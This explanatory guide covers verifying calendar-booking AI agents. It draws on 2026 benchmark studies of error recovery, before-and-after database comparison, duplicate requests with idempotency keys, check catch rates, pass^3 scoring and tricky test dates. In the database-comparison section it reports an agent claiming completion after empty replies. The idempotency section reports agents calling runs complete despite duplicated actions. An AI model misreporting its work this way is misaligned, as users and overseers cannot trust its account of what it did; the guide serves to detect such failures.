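Agents repair many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this with ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every label. Of 1,403 errors, the agents fixed 725 without help.

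In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's site. Among the errors that agents fixed, the median repair took two steps for tasks in desktop applications and browsers and three for a separate set of web tasks, although one repair took 78. These figures leave out the other 678 errors, which the agents hadn't fixed by the end of the run.

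Fixing only some of the errors seems to have helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some, and 20.6% when they fixed none. Harder tasks probably produce more errors, which would explain part of the gap. Newer models also fixed a larger share of their errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%.

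Text in the wrong field shows up in the next screenshot, but a misread date or price can stay hidden much longer because the agent goes on to use it as if it were correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, from the earliest error to the final failure. A misread or overlooked observation led to failure after a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for a wrong decision and 5 for an invented fact. There were only 10 cases of misreading, so the difference could easily be chance.

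The better-supported finding is that agents rarely used evidence of their errors. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. No response removed the error completely. When the agents did change course, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back.

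The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which the agents used the evidence and recovered, which makes agents look worse than they are. A Claude model did all the labelling, and the researchers have not measured how closely people would agree with its labels. Almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system, so they provide no direct evidence about calendars.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. The researchers joined short tasks into long ones, so that a value from one application became the input for work in another. A program had already worked out the correct value at each step, which helped them trace a failure to its cause. They labelled 619 failed runs by six agents. The median error became evident 17 steps after the agent made it. Of the 602 errors that became evident, 361 did so only at the final step.

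The researchers then replayed the failed runs to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake and let the same agent carry on without a warning. No agent recognised more than 44.0% of its mistakes from any starting point. GPT-5.5 had the highest task success rate, at only 25.5%, even though just one of three attempts had to succeed. Under the same rule, it had succeeded 85.0% of the time on the shorter original tasks. Runs in which the agent noticed the mistake succeeded only slightly more often than the others, at 15.6% against 12.2%.

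In one of these failures, the user wanted five events with guests, colours and reminders in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, created the five events in the computer's own Calendar program instead. They were visible on the screen, but the shared calendar stayed empty and nobody received an invitation.

Reading these events back from the program that created them would have found all five, so the software has to look in the calendar the user named, preferably by another route such as the web calendar's API. A check of the guest list would also have failed here, which is a good reason to compare every field, not just the time.

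### Comparing the calendar before and after

Read-back checks only the entry the agent meant to write, so it can miss other changes the agent made. Suppose the agent in Lhotka's story had finally created the roundtable at 4 pm. Reading back that event would have confirmed it was correct, but the four wrong entries at 11 am would have remained.

Comparing the whole system before and after a task reveals any unintended changes left behind. *Agent-Diff* uses this method to score agents on 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including 60 in Google Calendar. The software saves the database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each task comes with a list of expected changes. The agent fails if it makes any other change, except to fields that the test ignores, such as the time of the last update.

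In one task, the user wants a new calendar called "Cosmic Voyagers HQ", with write access for a co-organiser, a party on Saturday at midnight, and a second event when a colleague is free. The agent also has to delete a cancelled event from the user's main calendar. An agent that did all this but deleted another event as well would score zero.

Comparing the databases is a much better test than the agent's own report. In one of the file-storage tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried the wrong function, got empty replies and then reported that it had finished. The comparison would show that the requested change was missing. An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route also passes this test, but may fail one that requires particular tool calls.

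Nine models took the test without documentation for the services. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed 76% of the tasks, and Llama 4 Scout completed 29%. The nine did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

The method can miss messages sent from a calendar. If an agent creates a wrong event and deletes it a minute later, the two saved copies may be identical even though a guest has received an invitation. *Agent-Diff* excludes notifications from its score. Developers testing a booking agent should also log outgoing messages.

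Other people may edit a live calendar while the agent works, so the agent may not have made every change. The software can compare the changes with its log of the agent's tool calls. Someone else probably made any change that has no matching call. If a call succeeded but the calendar doesn't show the matching change, that needs investigation.

### Undoing a wrong entry

To undo a change to an existing event, the software has to save the earlier version before the agent changes it. To undo the creation of a new event, the software needs only the event's identifier. An agent that searches by title instead of using the identifier might delete the original roundtable along with its own copies.

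If Dana's call is on the wrong day, moving the existing event can send her one update, while deleting it and creating another can send her a cancellation and a new invitation. Neither unsends the first invitation, so the agent should tell the user that Dana received the wrong time so the user can contact her.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier point can make things worse, because it removes the mistake from the agent's memory but leaves the calendar and Dana's inbox as they are. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. The log of completed actions should therefore be kept where a restore won't change it.

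An agent that can complete a task may still fail to recover when something goes wrong. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.54% of 2,880 trials when everything worked. When the researchers added a fault to tasks the agents could otherwise complete, the agents recovered in 46.72% of cases.

### Repeated requests and unique keys

Suppose the agent sends the request to create Dana's event and gets no reply. The request may never have reached the calendar, or the calendar may have created the event and only the reply got lost. If the agent tries again, Dana may receive two invitations.

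Read-back can usually settle whether a request went through. If the event exists, the agent leaves it alone, and otherwise it sends the request again. But the first request may still be on its way. If the agent checks after ten seconds, finds nothing and sends a second request, the first may arrive a minute later and create a duplicate event.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle these cases. Its test system, LIMBO, simulates six services, including email, billing and support tickets. It has no calendar, but a repeated email or ticket causes the same kind of duplicate. LIMBO recorded every completed action, including those the agent later reversed, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The study covered 25,930 runs across nine models.

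The instructions told the models to do everything exactly once. When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs and weaker ones in 18%. Even the strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

Better checking can't help an agent tell a delayed request from a lost one, because the agent receives the same information in both cases until the delayed request arrives. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough. Waiting works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few services do. If requests take at most one minute to arrive and new entries take at most two more to appear in searches, the agent can search after three minutes and safely decide whether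 to try again.

To prevent duplicates, the software attaches a unique key to each intended action and sends the same key with every retry. The service carries out the action only once per key. In Li's tests, letting agents attach a key to every write action reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. In each remaining case, the agent had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key when it tried again.

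The software should create and store the key so the agent can't change it. A key computed from the request's text is unreliable because the model may word its second attempt differently. In Google Calendar, an event identifier chosen by the software can serve as the key.

Hidden retries are worth looking for because they can duplicate actions. When software between the agent and the services automatically repeated failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents' own reports were no help in finding duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

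### Estimating what still gets through

No check catches everything, but a developer can estimate how many errors remain. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 bookings and 40 are wrong before any checks. The validators catch 50% of them, the user's confirmation catches 60% of what is left, and read-back catches 50% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration:

wrong bookings left = 40 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4

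The calculation works only if each rate describes the errors that reach that check. Suppose the developer had instead tested each check separately on all 40 errors, and they caught 20, 24 and 20. If the 24 included every error the other two checks caught, perhaps because those were the easy ones, 16 would remain. If the checks caught different errors, there might be none left. The developer can only find out by recording which errors each check catches and counting the overlap.

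A shared clock is the most likely reason for several checks to miss the same error. If the server's date is a day behind, the date library computes the wrong "tomorrow", the validators accept it, and read-back compares the stored entry with the same wrong date. A busy user may approve it too. If 10 of the 40 errors come from that clock and no check catches them, the checks reduce the other 30 to 3, and 13 errors get through instead of 4. A fourth check that used the same clock would also miss those 10.

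It helps if one check uses a clock other than the software's own. Web servers usually include the date and time in each reply, so the software can compare the calendar service's clock with its own. If the two differ by more than a few minutes, the software should stop booking and alert the developer.

The catch rates have to come from tests. A developer can plant known mistakes in a test calendar, such as an old offset, a missing guest or the wrong calendar, and count how many each check finds. This doesn't measure mistakes that nobody thought to plant. To find those, someone has to compare a random sample of real bookings with the conversations that led to them.

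The sample must be fairly large. If 4 in 1,000 bookings are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors about two times in three. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n bookings contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 bookings.

Small error rates add up over many bookings. At 99% reliability per booking, the chance that 20 bookings all succeed is 0.99^20, or 82%. In the example with three checks, that chance is 44% without the checks. It rises to 92% if the checks miss only 4 errors per 1,000 bookings and someone correctly fixes the errors they catch. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a wrong clock tends to ruin every booking on the same evening, so failures are concentrated among a few users.

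### Scores from repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same test can give different results, as they did for Su and colleagues. Kraishan found that two runs of the same task with no added faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, although a different result isn't always wrong.

Benchmarks combine repeated runs in two ways. Hu and colleagues use pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. The other score, usually written pass^3, requires all three to succeed. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task, its pass@3 is 99.9% and its pass^3 is 72.9%.

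Pass@3 suits work such as drafting, where someone can pick the best of several attempts. A calendar agent sends the invitation before anyone can reject a wrong attempt, so a developer choosing a booking agent should look for pass^3, or calculate it from the individual runs.

An average success rate is not enough to calculate either score. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^3 is 50%. The other succeeds half of the time on every task, so its pass^3 is only 12.5%, although its pass@3 is 87.5%. The first agent is easier to use safely because the developer can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

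With more than three runs of a task, the developer can average over every possible group of three. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 120 such groups, and 56 of them contain only successes:

pass^3 = 56 ÷ 120 = 47%

The result for the whole benchmark is the average of these values over all tasks.

### Dates worth testing

Most days of the year are easy. A developer who tests an agent on an ordinary Wednesday in May will miss the mistakes that appear only around a clock change or at the end of a year. With a virtual clock, these dates take no longer to test than any others. All the times below are for a user in New York:

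| Current time | Request | Correct entry | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 March 2027, 10:00 | "Monday at 9 am" | Monday 15 March 2027, 09:00, UTC-4 | Keeping the winter offset |
| Monday 26 October 2026, 10:00 | "Wednesday at 3 pm London time" | Wednesday 28 October 2026, 11:00 | Assuming that London is always five hours ahead |
| Wednesday 7 October 2026, 23:59 | "Tomorrow at 10 am" | Thursday 8 October 2026, 10:00 | Using the date on which the model replies |
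| Monday 28 December 2026, 10:00 | "5 January at noon" | Tuesday 5 January 2027, 12:00 | Keeping the old year |
| Sunday 28 February 2027, 10:00 | "Tomorrow at 10 am" | Monday 1 March 2027, 10:00 | Adding a 29 February |
| Monday 28 February 2028, 10:00 | "Tomorrow at 10 am" | Tuesday 29 February 2028, 10:00 | Leaving out 29 February |

For the test just before midnight, the software should delay the model's reply until 00:01, because the error appears only if the date changes before the reply arrives.

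In some tests, the agent should pass only if it asks the user a question instead of creating an entry. If a user says "tomorrow" at half past midnight on Thursday, they may mean Friday, or they may mean Thursday after they've slept. A request for 29 February 2027 names a date that doesn't exist. And if a user asks for a yearly reminder starting on 29 February 2028, a plain yearly rule under RFC 5545 won't produce another one until 2032, so the agent should ask which day to use in the years between.

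Each test needs several runs, with the calendar and sent messages compared before and after each run. When a developer finds a wrong booking in real use, they can save the conversation, the calendar and the clock setting as a new test, and run it whenever the model, the prompt or a tool changes.
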